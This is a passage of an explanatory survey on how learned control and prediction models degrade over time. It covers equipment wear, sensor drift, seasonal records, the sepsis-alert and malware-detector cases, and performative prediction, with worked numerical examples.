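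Cleaning is also an exception to the usual preference for recent data. The day after a chiller is cleaned, last week's records describe a fouled machine, and the records that best match its current state may date from just after the previous cleaning, a year or more ago. Engineers can add the time since the last cleaning to the controller's inputs. This records part of the hidden change, so they can check whether the data's support includes a freshly cleaned chiller. The log must span at least one full cycle of fouling and cleaning, and someone must reliably enter the cleaning dates.

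### Why the experiment cannot show how a fixed policy ages

Luo and colleagues report no ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure the difference, because three months was too short to run reliable ones. To measure what daily retraining contributed, they would have had to alternate BCOOLER with a copy that was not retrained, running each long enough to cover a fair range of weather and loads. Short trials would not have been reliable because the plant itself kept changing.

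BCOOLER's savings grew during the test, which the team says may have been due to more data, software fixes or autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Any of these could also have hidden a loss from wear. The experiment is good evidence that a learned controller with fixed limits, daily retraining and a fallback can save energy for three months. It did not test a policy trained on a fixed log and never updated, the case the support-based argument is about.

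### Two thousand hours in a data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to that case. Their policy set the fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. They trained it only on historical logs, which held about 320,000 records from roughly 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. The conventional controllers that produced these logs had rarely changed their temperature targets, so the recorded actions covered a narrow range.

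The training rewards low energy use and penalises high temperatures and departures from the logged actions. It also uses a model of heat flow in the room, built to respect the time-reversal symmetry of physical laws, which helps the policy generalise beyond the logged data. The training is therefore less strict than a pure support constraint.

Between January and December 2024, the system ran for more than 2,000 hours. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14% to 21% lower than under the conventional controllers. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the safety or operating limits, including the 25 °C limit for air reaching the servers. The 21% figure compares 24 hours in November with two short periods in May, so changes in the room or the equipment could account for part of it. A separate comparison on consecutive days in November also showed a clear drop when the policy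 took over.

This is encouraging evidence that a policy trained on a narrow log can work in a real plant. As a test of wear, it has several limits:

- The hours add up to 83 days, spread over many runs, and the longest run that the paper describes lasted 14 days. Chillers foul over months to years.
- In the 14-day run the policy controlled four of the room's ten cooling units. The conventional controllers ran the other six and could have compensated for mistakes. They also stayed below 25 °C when they ran all the units for the next two weeks.
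- If violations occur at random and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 28 days.
- Zhan and colleagues write that operators can collect new data and retrain every few months, but they do not report a test of whether an old policy gets worse without this.

The logs may help with ordinary wear, because 15 to 20 months of data can include equipment in different conditions. Some upstream problems also show up in the policy's inputs, which include the temperature of the water entering each cooling unit. If a fouled chiller delivers warmer water, the policy receives a different state. Dirt on a cooling unit's own coil is harder to recognise, because it changes how much cooling the unit provides with the same water and fan speed.

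Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one commercial site and that their policy handles safety through penalties in the reward, which may not be enough in some special conditions.

### Longer and more recent evidence

Field tests of any length are rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of control methods. Eighteen had tested only in simulation or on recorded workloads, two had used a testbed or field deployment, and three reported results from a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are rough. The review also notes, citing a 2025 study of operating buildings, that learned controllers have performed worse under changing conditions in the field.

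In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a system for valves in hotel air-conditioning that includes a temperature forecaster and a learned controller. They replayed 18 months of one hotel's data, the longest record in this section, through the forecaster, which updated itself after every five-minute step. Its average error over the 18 months was between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, depending on the type of equipment, and the error showed no upward trend in the last 25 days. So, at least for forecasting, a small model that learns continuously can stay accurate for a building through every season.

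The controller has a more limited record. Since September 2026 it has advised on 104 units in the same hotel, but the building does not act on its advice. Even so, the trial revealed gaps in the old data. The exported log had shown the fans in small room units as always on, but they were off in 23% of the trial's readings from those units. Ali and colleagues could not yet calculate the effect on energy use because a meter was awaiting repair.

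Measurements from their second hotel show a familiar input leading to a new outcome. In December 2025 the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier at the same peak enthalpy, a measure of the heat and moisture in the outdoor air. This pushed the bias of a model that predicts the hotel's energy use to 7.85%, above the accepted limit of 5%. They call the change a regime shift but don't name a cause, so wear may not be responsible. A check on the weather data alone could not have detected the change.

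The forecaster learns continuously, with checks that reject missing and impossible values and limit how far any single reading can change the model. After three recorded temperature spikes of 3 to 5 °C, its errors settled within one to nine steps. But if a thermometer's readings drift upward by 0.1 °C a month, they pass every check, and the forecaster gradually learns to predict the wrong readings. Its measured error stays low because the same thermometer supplies both the inputs and the target values.

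Engineers who can't wait years for a field test can simulate wear instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested its heating policy on simulated buildings with degraded insulation before using it in a real one, and the policy kept the rooms comfortable. Such a test covers only the forms of wear engineers thought to simulate.

### Correcting an unknown sensor error

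If only the sensors have changed, it may be possible to keep the old policy and correct its inputs. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, propose a method for this called FORL. They assume that the training data came from accurate sensors and that, after deployment, every reading contains an unknown error:

> oₜ = sₜ + b

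Here sₜ is the true state at step t, oₜ is the reading, and b is an offset that stays constant during one episode, such as a day, and changes between episodes. A single reading isn't enough to separate sₜ from b, because 9 °C could be a true 9 °C with no offset or a true 6 °C with an offset of 3 °C. FORL combines two sources of information about b.

First, FORL forecasts the offset from past offsets, which requires measurements of them, for example from earlier recalibrations. Lag-Llama, a general forecasting model, produces a range of plausible offsets for the coming episodes. During the first few steps of an episode, FORL subtracts the average forecast from each reading and gives the result to the policy.

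Next, it uses recent movement. A constant offset cancels out of the difference between two readings:

> oₜ − oₜ₋₁ = (sₜ + b) − (sₜ₋₁ + b) = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

The changes in the readings are therefore correct even when the readings themselves are wrong. Suppose a robot in a maze moves three steps north and then hits a wall. It must be directly south of a wall, which leaves only a few possible places. FORL trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on the original log to generate candidates for the true state that fit the latest actions and changes in the readings. The candidates can form several clusters, one for each possible place.

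Finally, FORL subtracts each forecast offset from the current reading to get a set of possible states, and picks the one closest to any of the diffusion model's proposals. With several sensors, it does this separately for each. Suppose a thermometer reads 9.0 °C and the forecast offsets are 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1 degrees. The possible true temperatures are 7.5, 7.0 and 5.9 °C. If the diffusion model's proposals, based on recent movement, are 4.0, 6.0 and 11.0 °C, FORL picks 5.9 °C because it is 0.1 degrees from the 6.0 °C proposal. The policy acts on this estimate and needs no retraining.

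Ada and colleagues tested FORL on simulated tasks, with offsets taken from five real-world time-series datasets. The table gives average scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. All four columns use the same underlying policy.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast and noise-robust method | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
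| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

FORL had the best average on every task, but the gain in the kitchen was small, and on one set of offsets in the large maze it scored only 12. The movement model alone, with no past offsets to forecast from, scored about two and a half times as high as the uncorrected policy. The method also helped when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode. These scores measure task success, so they don't show how often a corrected policy would break a safety limit.

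Mazes suit the method because walls make movement differ from place to place. A cooling plant may offer fewer clues. If water at 4 °C and water at 7 °C respond to the chiller in nearly the same way, changes in the reading do little to show which temperature is correct. A good controller also holds the reading at its target, which leaves hardly any change to learn from. In the earlier example, where a thermometer reads three degrees too high and the water is at 1 °C, FORL would depend mostly on its forecast of the offset.

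Ada and colleagues name the restriction to additive errors as a limitation. Their set-up also assumes that the true dynamics match those in the log, and equipment wear breaks this assumption. Suppose a fouled chiller cools the water by only 0.2 degrees per step, and in the log such slow cooling occurred only when the water was already near 5 °C. The movement model will propose states near 5 °C even if the water is at 9 °C and the thermometer is accurate. If the forecast offsets allow it, FORL then replaces the accurate reading with a wrong one and passes it to the policy. In the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, heat exchangers foul and sensors drift at the same time, so an operator would first have to find out which had caused the change.

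## What happens when seasons turn and people change their habits?

Seasons recur, unlike the scale that builds up in a chiller until somebody removes it. Next July will resemble last July, so last July's records will become useful again, and a log that runs for long enough can cover this kind of change. But the people in the building may follow a routine for years and then drop it for good. More records from before that change won't help, because none of them describe the new conditions.

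### How long the log needs to be

The imaginary chiller log covers 104 days, so if it started in May, it contains no autumn or winter. Luo and colleagues also started with less than a year of data from their real plants.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained the same neural network on weather data from Basel, once with a full year of data and once with three months. With only three months, the errors followed a much stronger cycle and reached higher peaks.

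The season can matter even when the data doesn't show it. Vela and colleagues also predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times, usually less than an hour ahead. The data showed no sign of a seasonal pattern, but the models' errors still rose and fell over 365 days. A log of less than a year is therefore risky even for quantities that look the same all year round. But in a very long log, more of the records are out of date.

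### Combinations missing from the log

Even a full year can have gaps that are invisible when all the records are pooled. Suppose the office log covers 250 working days:

| | Office full | Office half empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 °C | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Above 30 °C | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 250 |

The dataset has 30 hot days and 200 days of full occupancy, but no days with both, because all the hot days fell in the summer holidays. If heat and occupancy were unrelated, about 24 days would have had both. If a heatwave comes in June next year, the plant will have to cool a full office on a hot day for the first time. Checking temperature and occupancy separately will show nothing unusual.

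Engineers can look for such gaps by counting combinations of measurements, but the number grows quickly. Ten measurements with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, almost six times the number of records in the chiller log. Most of the combinations missing from the log will never occur, so someone who knows the building has to judge which might.

The log can also have hidden gaps in the actions it covers. Suppose that on 22 °C days the operators ran one chiller in April and two in September, when the walls still held the summer's heat. If the controller's state includes neither the month nor the wall temperature, the pooled log contains both choices at 22 °C, and a support constraint allows either. But every record of one chiller being enough at 22 °C comes from April, and in September one chiller might let the water get too warm. Adding the month to the state would reveal the gap but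 leave fewer records for each state.

### How often a year breaks the record

Some gaps are certain to appear eventually, because every log has a hottest day. Take the highest temperature of each year, and assume that these yearly maxima are independent, have the same distribution and never tie. With n recorded years and one future year, each of the n + 1 years is equally likely to contain the highest value. Hence

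> Pr(next year exceeds every recorded year) = 1 / (n + 1)

The chance that the next year sets a new record is 50% after one year of data and 9% after ten, whatever the shape of the distribution. After n years of data, the chance that at least one of the next m years sets a new record is m / (n + m). A plant with ten years of data and ten years of service ahead therefore has a 50% chance of meeting a hotter day than any in its log. If it had only one year of data, the chance over the same ten years of service would be 91%.

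A controller also depends on more than one measurement. If five measurements each have a yearly high and a yearly low, and all ten extremes are independent, the chance that at least one breaks its ten-year record next year is 61%. The rule doesn't give the size of the excess, and a day 0.1 °C hotter than the record is unlikely to cause problems for a chiller.

A warming trend breaks the assumption that all years have the same distribution. To see the effect, suppose that the yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes, with a spread (scale parameter) of β, and that the whole distribution moves up by c degrees a year. A year's chance of holding the record is then proportional to e raised to the power of its position divided by β. With r = c/β, next year's chance of beating n recorded years is

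> (1 − e⁻ʳ) / (1 − e⁻ʳ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾)

The table uses invented values of 0.05 °C of warming a year and a spread of 1 °C.

| Years of data | Chance of a new record, no trend | Chance with warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Over a few years the trend hardly matters. Without it, engineers could make the risk as small as they like by collecting more years of data, but with this trend the risk never falls below 4.9%, because summers from long ago were too cool to match next year's.

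### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

People's habits are part of the dynamics. If office staff used to arrive between seven and nine, and a new tenant's staff all arrive at eight, the readings at 7:45 may be the same as before, but the demand for cooling will then rise much faster. This is the same kind of concept shift as in the dusty server room, and it can happen overnight.

Hospitals went through such a change in spring 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model's score from 0 to 100 is the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours, and the university's hospital set the alert to go off at 6.

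*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, and that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Suppose a group of patients with identical readings has a 6% risk of sepsis. If an equal number of COVID-19 patients arrive with the same readings but no bacterial infection, the true risk for a patient with those readings halves to 3%, but the score stays at 6 and still triggers the alert.

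In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the data by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
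| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were missing. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The share rose further, to 21%, because there were another 410 alerts a day.

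Those extra alerts could have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but give no accuracy figures either. The two papers share an author, Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee for such systems. So there is good evidence that the model's output changed sharply and overloaded nurses, but less evidence about how much its predictions got worse.

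When patients or hospitals change their habits, nobody can be sure at first from the data alone whether the change will reverse. Finlayson and colleagues mention that patients may seek tests with fewer symptoms after a celebrity's diagnosis, a habit that may soon fade. They also note that hospitals recorded more sepsis diagnoses once these paid better than other causes of death, a change that could last as long as the payment rules do.

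*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, from 2022, estimates the effect of a slower change. Its example is an intensive care sepsis model trained on patients admitted in 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would among patients from 2008–2010.

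### Did drift end Zillow's home-buying business?

In November 2021 the property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and sold them on. The company's own documents support only part of the popular explanation, which is that its pricing model was trained on one housing market and failed in another.

Zillow's own reports show that its home-price forecasts were bad. Zillow Group (2021) announced that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with US regulators, lists $407.9 million of such write-downs for 2021 and a pre-tax loss of $881 million in the segment that included Zillow Offers.

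But bad forecasts don't prove that a learned relationship had gone out of date. Zillow Group (2021) told investors on an earnings call that it had misjudged prices in both directions, with its return per home falling from 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected −5% to −7% in the fourth. These errors could also mean that nobody could have predicted prices well enough in 2021, even with a new model. The company also wasn't relying on old software, since it upgraded the Zestimate, its home valuation model, that year to react faster to market trends.

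Zillow's staff may also have overruled the algorithm. Shareholders suing the company allege that managers raised its offers by up to 7% to catch up with competitors. If managers had added 7% to every offer, this alone would account for more than half of the swing in returns. The shareholders also allege that cuts to contractors' pay and work left a backlog of unrenovated homes. Zillow blamed a renovation backlog when it paused purchases that October. Both allegations appear in a court ruling that Zillow Group (2026) included in a petition to the US Supreme Court.

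The allegations are unproven. An appeals court agreed in 2025 only that the shareholders can sue as a group, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. Drift may have contributed to the losses, but the filings don't separate its effect from those of ordinary unpredictability, managers' decisions and the backlog. The Zillow case is therefore weak evidence for how quickly a model trained on old data fails.

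### Where the 91% figure comes from

Vela and colleagues tested four standard prediction methods on each of 32 datasets and observed degradation over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. This result is the source of the common claim that 91% of AI models get worse over time.

For each combination, they simulated many deployments at random dates. They trained a model on the year before the date t₀, waited for a period dT, and compared its mean squared error (MSE) with the error at the start:

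> relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues use this threshold elsewhere in the paper, but they don't say how large or long-lasting an increase in error had to be to count towards the 91%. A small rise may therefore count the same as a severe one.

The sample is also narrow. Of the 32 datasets, fifteen cover flight delays at US airports, eleven cover share prices, four cover waiting times at outpatient clinics, and two cover the weather in Basel. Every model predicted a number, and none chose actions. The researchers picked datasets without abrupt changes and kept only models that predicted well at first. The claim that "91% of AI models degrade" extends the result to all models, including classifiers and control policies, which the study did not test.

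The choice of model can matter as much as the age of its training data. Some models' error barely changed for several years. On one weather dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They checked that the quantity being predicted had no abrupt changes, but its relationship to the inputs could still have changed, as it did for fevers and sepsis.

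### Decay with and without an adversary

More recent studies follow models over calendar time, often using the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 100%. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) trained language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. Patients' ages, the fracture rate and the scanners' software had all changed. With standard training, a model with four billion parameters averaged 87% over 90-day windows, with a standard deviation of 6 points. These figures do not show whether the model got steadily worse, but they rule out a general collapse in performance.

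Malware detectors have a harder task because malware authors change their behaviour on purpose. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. An app counts as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. The table shows how a standard detector based on decision trees performed after training on apps from 2013 and 2014.

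| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–2014 | 97% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59% | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47% | 64% | 1.3% |

The ageing detector raised fewer false alarms than before, but missed almost two thirds of the malware. In Michigan, nurses complained within weeks that they were getting too many alerts. Users of a detector that raises too few alerts have no such reason to complain.

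The F1 scores exaggerate the sudden drops. They fell sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, and were higher from 2019 to 2022. But the dataset contains relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and F1 falls when malware is rarer. A detector that misses half of all malware and flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 66% when half the apps are malware, and 53% when one in twenty is. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on how common malware is, and it also rose steeply.

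In *McNdroid*, an overlapping team (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the decline with more kinds of data. They trained detectors only on apps from 2013. Detectors that examined an app's code and declared permissions scored around 90% on apps from 2014, about 40% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 28% to 36% on later ones. Adding records of how each app behaves when it runs and how its functions call each other raised the best of those later scores from 36% to 48%. Even a method that received labels for 400 new apps every month fell from 96% to 71%.

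Attackers probably cause only part of this decline. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than those of malware. Ordinary developers had adopted new Android functions and new ways of building apps. Neither study measures how much of the decline comes from attackers.

Some newer systems avoid training on old samples. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that analyse an app's behaviour without first learning from labelled malware. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on data from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, since general-purpose models available in 2026 could have learned about malware from those years. The agents also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some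 malicious behaviour never started during the test.

Unlike a hot summer, an attacker can look for the detector's weaknesses. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, a malicious program that disguises the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. If a disguise makes malware resemble the harmless apps in the training data, features that used to indicate a harmless app now belong to a malicious one. The rule for record temperatures doesn't help here, because it assumes that next year's value is another independent draw from the same distribution, while an attacker can choose the next app after seeing which earlier ones were caught.

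## How does a deployed policy change the world it was trained on?

Deploying a policy can cause changes that undermine the evidence that it is safe. Malware authors rewrite their programs because a detector caught the last version, and a chiller wears out sooner if its controller keeps switching it on and off. Other changes happen regardless of the policy, such as dust settling in a server room whatever the fan controller does.

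Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, distinguish three kinds of change. Passive nonstationarity comes only from outside factors, active nonstationarity from the policy's own past actions, and hybrid nonstationarity from both. A robot's motors are a hybrid case because they corrode over time and wear faster when the robot moves vigorously.

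### Familiar actions taken too often

Suppose the operators of the imaginary chiller plant started the second chiller twice a day, and the learned policy starts it six times a day. The policy starts it only in states where the operators sometimes did, so it stays inside the dataset's support. The concentrability ratio for a start is only 3, which counts as good coverage. But if a compressor lasts 20,000 starts, its life falls from 27 years to nine. A limit like the one on BCOOLER, which let a chiller turn on or off at most once every two hours, would still allow six starts a day.

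The effects of wear don't appear in the log, because all its outcomes come from a lightly used machine. Unless a sensor measures the wear, the controller can't detect it, just as it can't detect the dust in the server room.

A density constraint protects better than a support constraint here, because wear depends on how often the policy takes an action.

### The robot that runs every day

Chandak and colleagues illustrate active change with a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10, but it wears down the motors, which lowers all later rewards for walking and running by a small percentage. The table uses an assumed loss of 1% per run.

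| Days | Total reward, always running | Total reward, always walking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 80 |
| 48 | 383 | 384 |
| 100 | 634 | 800 |
| 365 | 974 | 2,920 |

If the robot runs every day, its total reward never exceeds 1,000. But running always earns 25% more that day than walking, however worn the motors are. A method built for passive change treats the falling rewards as externally caused and picks the better action for today's conditions, which is always running. This adds to the wear that is lowering the rewards. More data would not correct the mistake, because each daily comparison is accurate.

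### How OPEN predicts the effect of a new policy

To avoid this mistake, engineers need to know how a policy would perform after its own effects have built up. Chandak and colleagues developed a method called OPEN that estimates this from data collected under other policies. Suppose the operators made the robot run on 20% of days, and a new policy would make it run on 80%. OPEN then takes four steps:

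1. **Estimate how the new policy would have done on each past day.** OPEN multiplies the day's reward by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. The factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a running day and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a walking day. With new motors, the estimates are 40 and 2. They average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6, which is the correct value for the new policy.
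2. **Correct for who caused the wear.** The change from one day to the next came from the operators' choices. OPEN therefore applies the first day's factor to the second day's estimate as well, so that days after a run count for more. Under the new policy there would be more such days.
3. **Reduce the noise.** Single estimates of 40 or 2 are far from 9.6, and noise in the input of a regression distorts the slope. OPEN first predicts each day's performance from the estimate for the day before, and uses this smoother prediction as the input. This technique is called instrumental-variable regression. It works because the earlier estimate is related to the true performance but uncorrelated with the error in the current estimate.
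4. **Project forward.** OPEN fits a rule that predicts the next day's performance from the current day's. It then applies the rule repeatedly, using each prediction as the next input.

The final version of the method also moves the weights from the rewards to the regression errors, which makes the results less erratic.

OPEN allows the world to change but assumes that the way it changes stays fixed, which Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity. They also assume that a policy's current performance and the policy actually in use are enough to predict its next performance. Two chillers at 95% capacity would violate this assumption if one had a little scale in its tubes and the other had a bearing about to fail. A more general version uses several past performances, but would help only if the chillers' histories differed.

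Like SPIN, OPEN depends on what the operators tried, so it cannot evaluate running if they never let the robot run.

The team tested OPEN in four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine weakens in proportion to its average speed, insulin treatment for a patient whose body changes in cycles, and the dispatch of air ambulances. The last combines outside changes in demand with wear from use. They ran 30 trials for each task and speed of change. A method that ignores change made larger errors as change became faster. A method designed for passive change did better, and OPEN usually did better still, even for the insulin task, where all the change was passive. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely from trial to trial.

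In one run with the robot, the log came from a policy that mostly walked. From that log, OPEN correctly predicted that a policy that mostly ran would lose performance faster once deployed. The log covered 2,000 episodes, or five and a half years of daily tasks.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A simpler theory leaves out sequences of states and looks only at models whose predictions influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The high rate then makes default more likely. Their theory uses four concepts:

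- The **distribution map** D(θ) gives, for each model with parameters θ, the distribution of data that results from deploying it.
- The **sensitivity** ε limits how strongly the data respond. If the parameters of two models are a distance of 1 apart, the two resulting distributions differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.
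- A **performatively stable** model is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose the average watch time for one video is 10 minutes plus 0.5 times the prediction. The platform starts with a prediction of 0, measures the average watch time, uses it as the next prediction and repeats. The last column shows what happens if the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

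| Round of retraining | Prediction with feedback 0.5 | Prediction with feedback 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 260 |

With feedback of 0.5, the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, and each round of retraining halves the distance to it. With feedback of 1.2, the formula gives a stable prediction of −50, but each round multiplies the distance by 1.2, so predictions move away from it. The growth would stop because a real video ends, but the formula doesn't give the value where it stops.

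The general condition for convergence is

> ε < m / β

where m is a lower limit on how strongly the error function curves as the parameters change, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For squared error the two are equal, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/m. They also show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions does not hold. In one example, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

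The theory also assumes that the environment has no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that under this assumption the data depend on the current model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This is a reasonable approximation for drivers who follow a navigation app, but not for the robot, whose motors stay worn after it goes back to walking.

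### A stable model can be a bad one

Retraining can converge to a model that is not optimal, so engineers may be wrong to take convergence as a sign that the system has settled into a good state. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows when this happens. If predictions change only the average outcome and the error is squared, the stable model is also optimal, so 20 is the best prediction in the video example. Now suppose the prediction also affects how much the outcomes vary, with a standard deviation of 1 plus 0.5 times the prediction.

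| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 20 | 9 |
| Average outcome | 20 | 14.5 |
| Standard deviation of outcomes | 11 | 5.5 |
| Mean squared error | 121 | 60.5 |

The optimal prediction is 5.5 too low on average, but it keeps the outcomes much less scattered. By Kabra and Patel's formula, the stable model's error is higher than the optimal error by a fraction σ²/(1 − k)², where σ is the prediction's effect on the standard deviation and k is its effect on the average. Here the fraction is 0.25/0.25 = 1, so the stable model's error is twice the optimal error. With σ = 0.1 and k unchanged, it would be only 4% higher.

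The difference in safety can be far larger than the difference in error. Suppose the outcome is the load on a machine, which follows a normal distribution, and any load above 42 causes damage. The stable model then leads to damage in 2.3% of cases, and the optimal model in about one case in 3.5 million. Retraining would never produce the safer model, because 20 is the best prediction for the data that the stable model generates.

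Performative optimality does not guarantee safety either. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. With a bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance of the likelier side. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. Exaggerating reduces its error because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A model that predicted people's behaviour could also reduce its error by making them more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

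Kabra and Patel also prove that retraining on a fixed number of records per round never settles completely, because sampling error in one round affects the outcomes in the next. When only the average shifts, the long-run variance of the model's error is 1/(1 − k²) times that of a single round's sample, where k is the strength of the feedback. This factor is 1.3 when k is 0.5 and 5.3 when k is 0.9.

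Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large parameters or large changes to them, can remedy both problems. In the table's example, adding a penalty of 0.61 · θ²/2 to an error of half the squared difference moves the stable prediction from 20 to 9. But calculating the 0.61 requires knowing how the average and the spread respond to the model. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that the method is impractical without good estimates of these responses.

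### When the world drifts as well

A video platform's audience would change even if the platform never updated its predictions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this by mixing two sources of data:

> Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

In round t, a share αₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution Pₜ that does not depend on the model, and the rest responds to the model as before. The outside share weakens the feedback. If a quarter of viewers ignore how the platform displays its videos, feedback of 1.2 among the others becomes 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 overall, which is below 1, so retraining converges.

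The outside share can also make the target move, because each round now has its own stable model. Lee and Zrnic therefore add up the extra error that retraining causes, compared with using the stable model of each round, and prove that the total is at most

> L / (1 − c) · (initial distance from the stable model + total movement of the stable model)

Here c is the largest factor by which one round can multiply the distance to that round's stable model, and L caps how fast the error grows with distance. Retraining keeps up well if the stable model moves little in total. If the world drifts steadily, the limit grows with every round.

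The video example shows what steady drift does. Suppose the baseline of 10 minutes rises by d each round, and the feedback is 0.5. The stable prediction is always twice the baseline, so it moves up by 2d per round. Retraining halves the old gap, and then the target moves again:

> new gap = 0.5 · old gap + 2d

The gap settles where both sides are equal, at 4d. For feedback k, it is d/(1 − k)². The platform can observe the error between its prediction and the actual average, which is smaller, at d/(1 − k), or 2d in this case. Without feedback, retraining would trail by only d. With feedback of 0.9, the prediction misses the actual average by 10d and trails the stable point by 100d. So when a model influences its own data, a rate of drift that regular retraining could otherwise handle easily can cause large errors.

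Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers. A larger share of the outside distribution led to more extra error when that distribution changed at random, but less when it stayed fixed. The customers' records were real, but the researchers chose the formula for how people react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated people's reactions in their credit-scoring experiment. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues uses bank loans, school graduation and traffic as guiding examples, but gives no measured effects for them. These works are therefore good evidence of what feedback of a given strength would do, but not of how strong it is in any particular bank or power plant.

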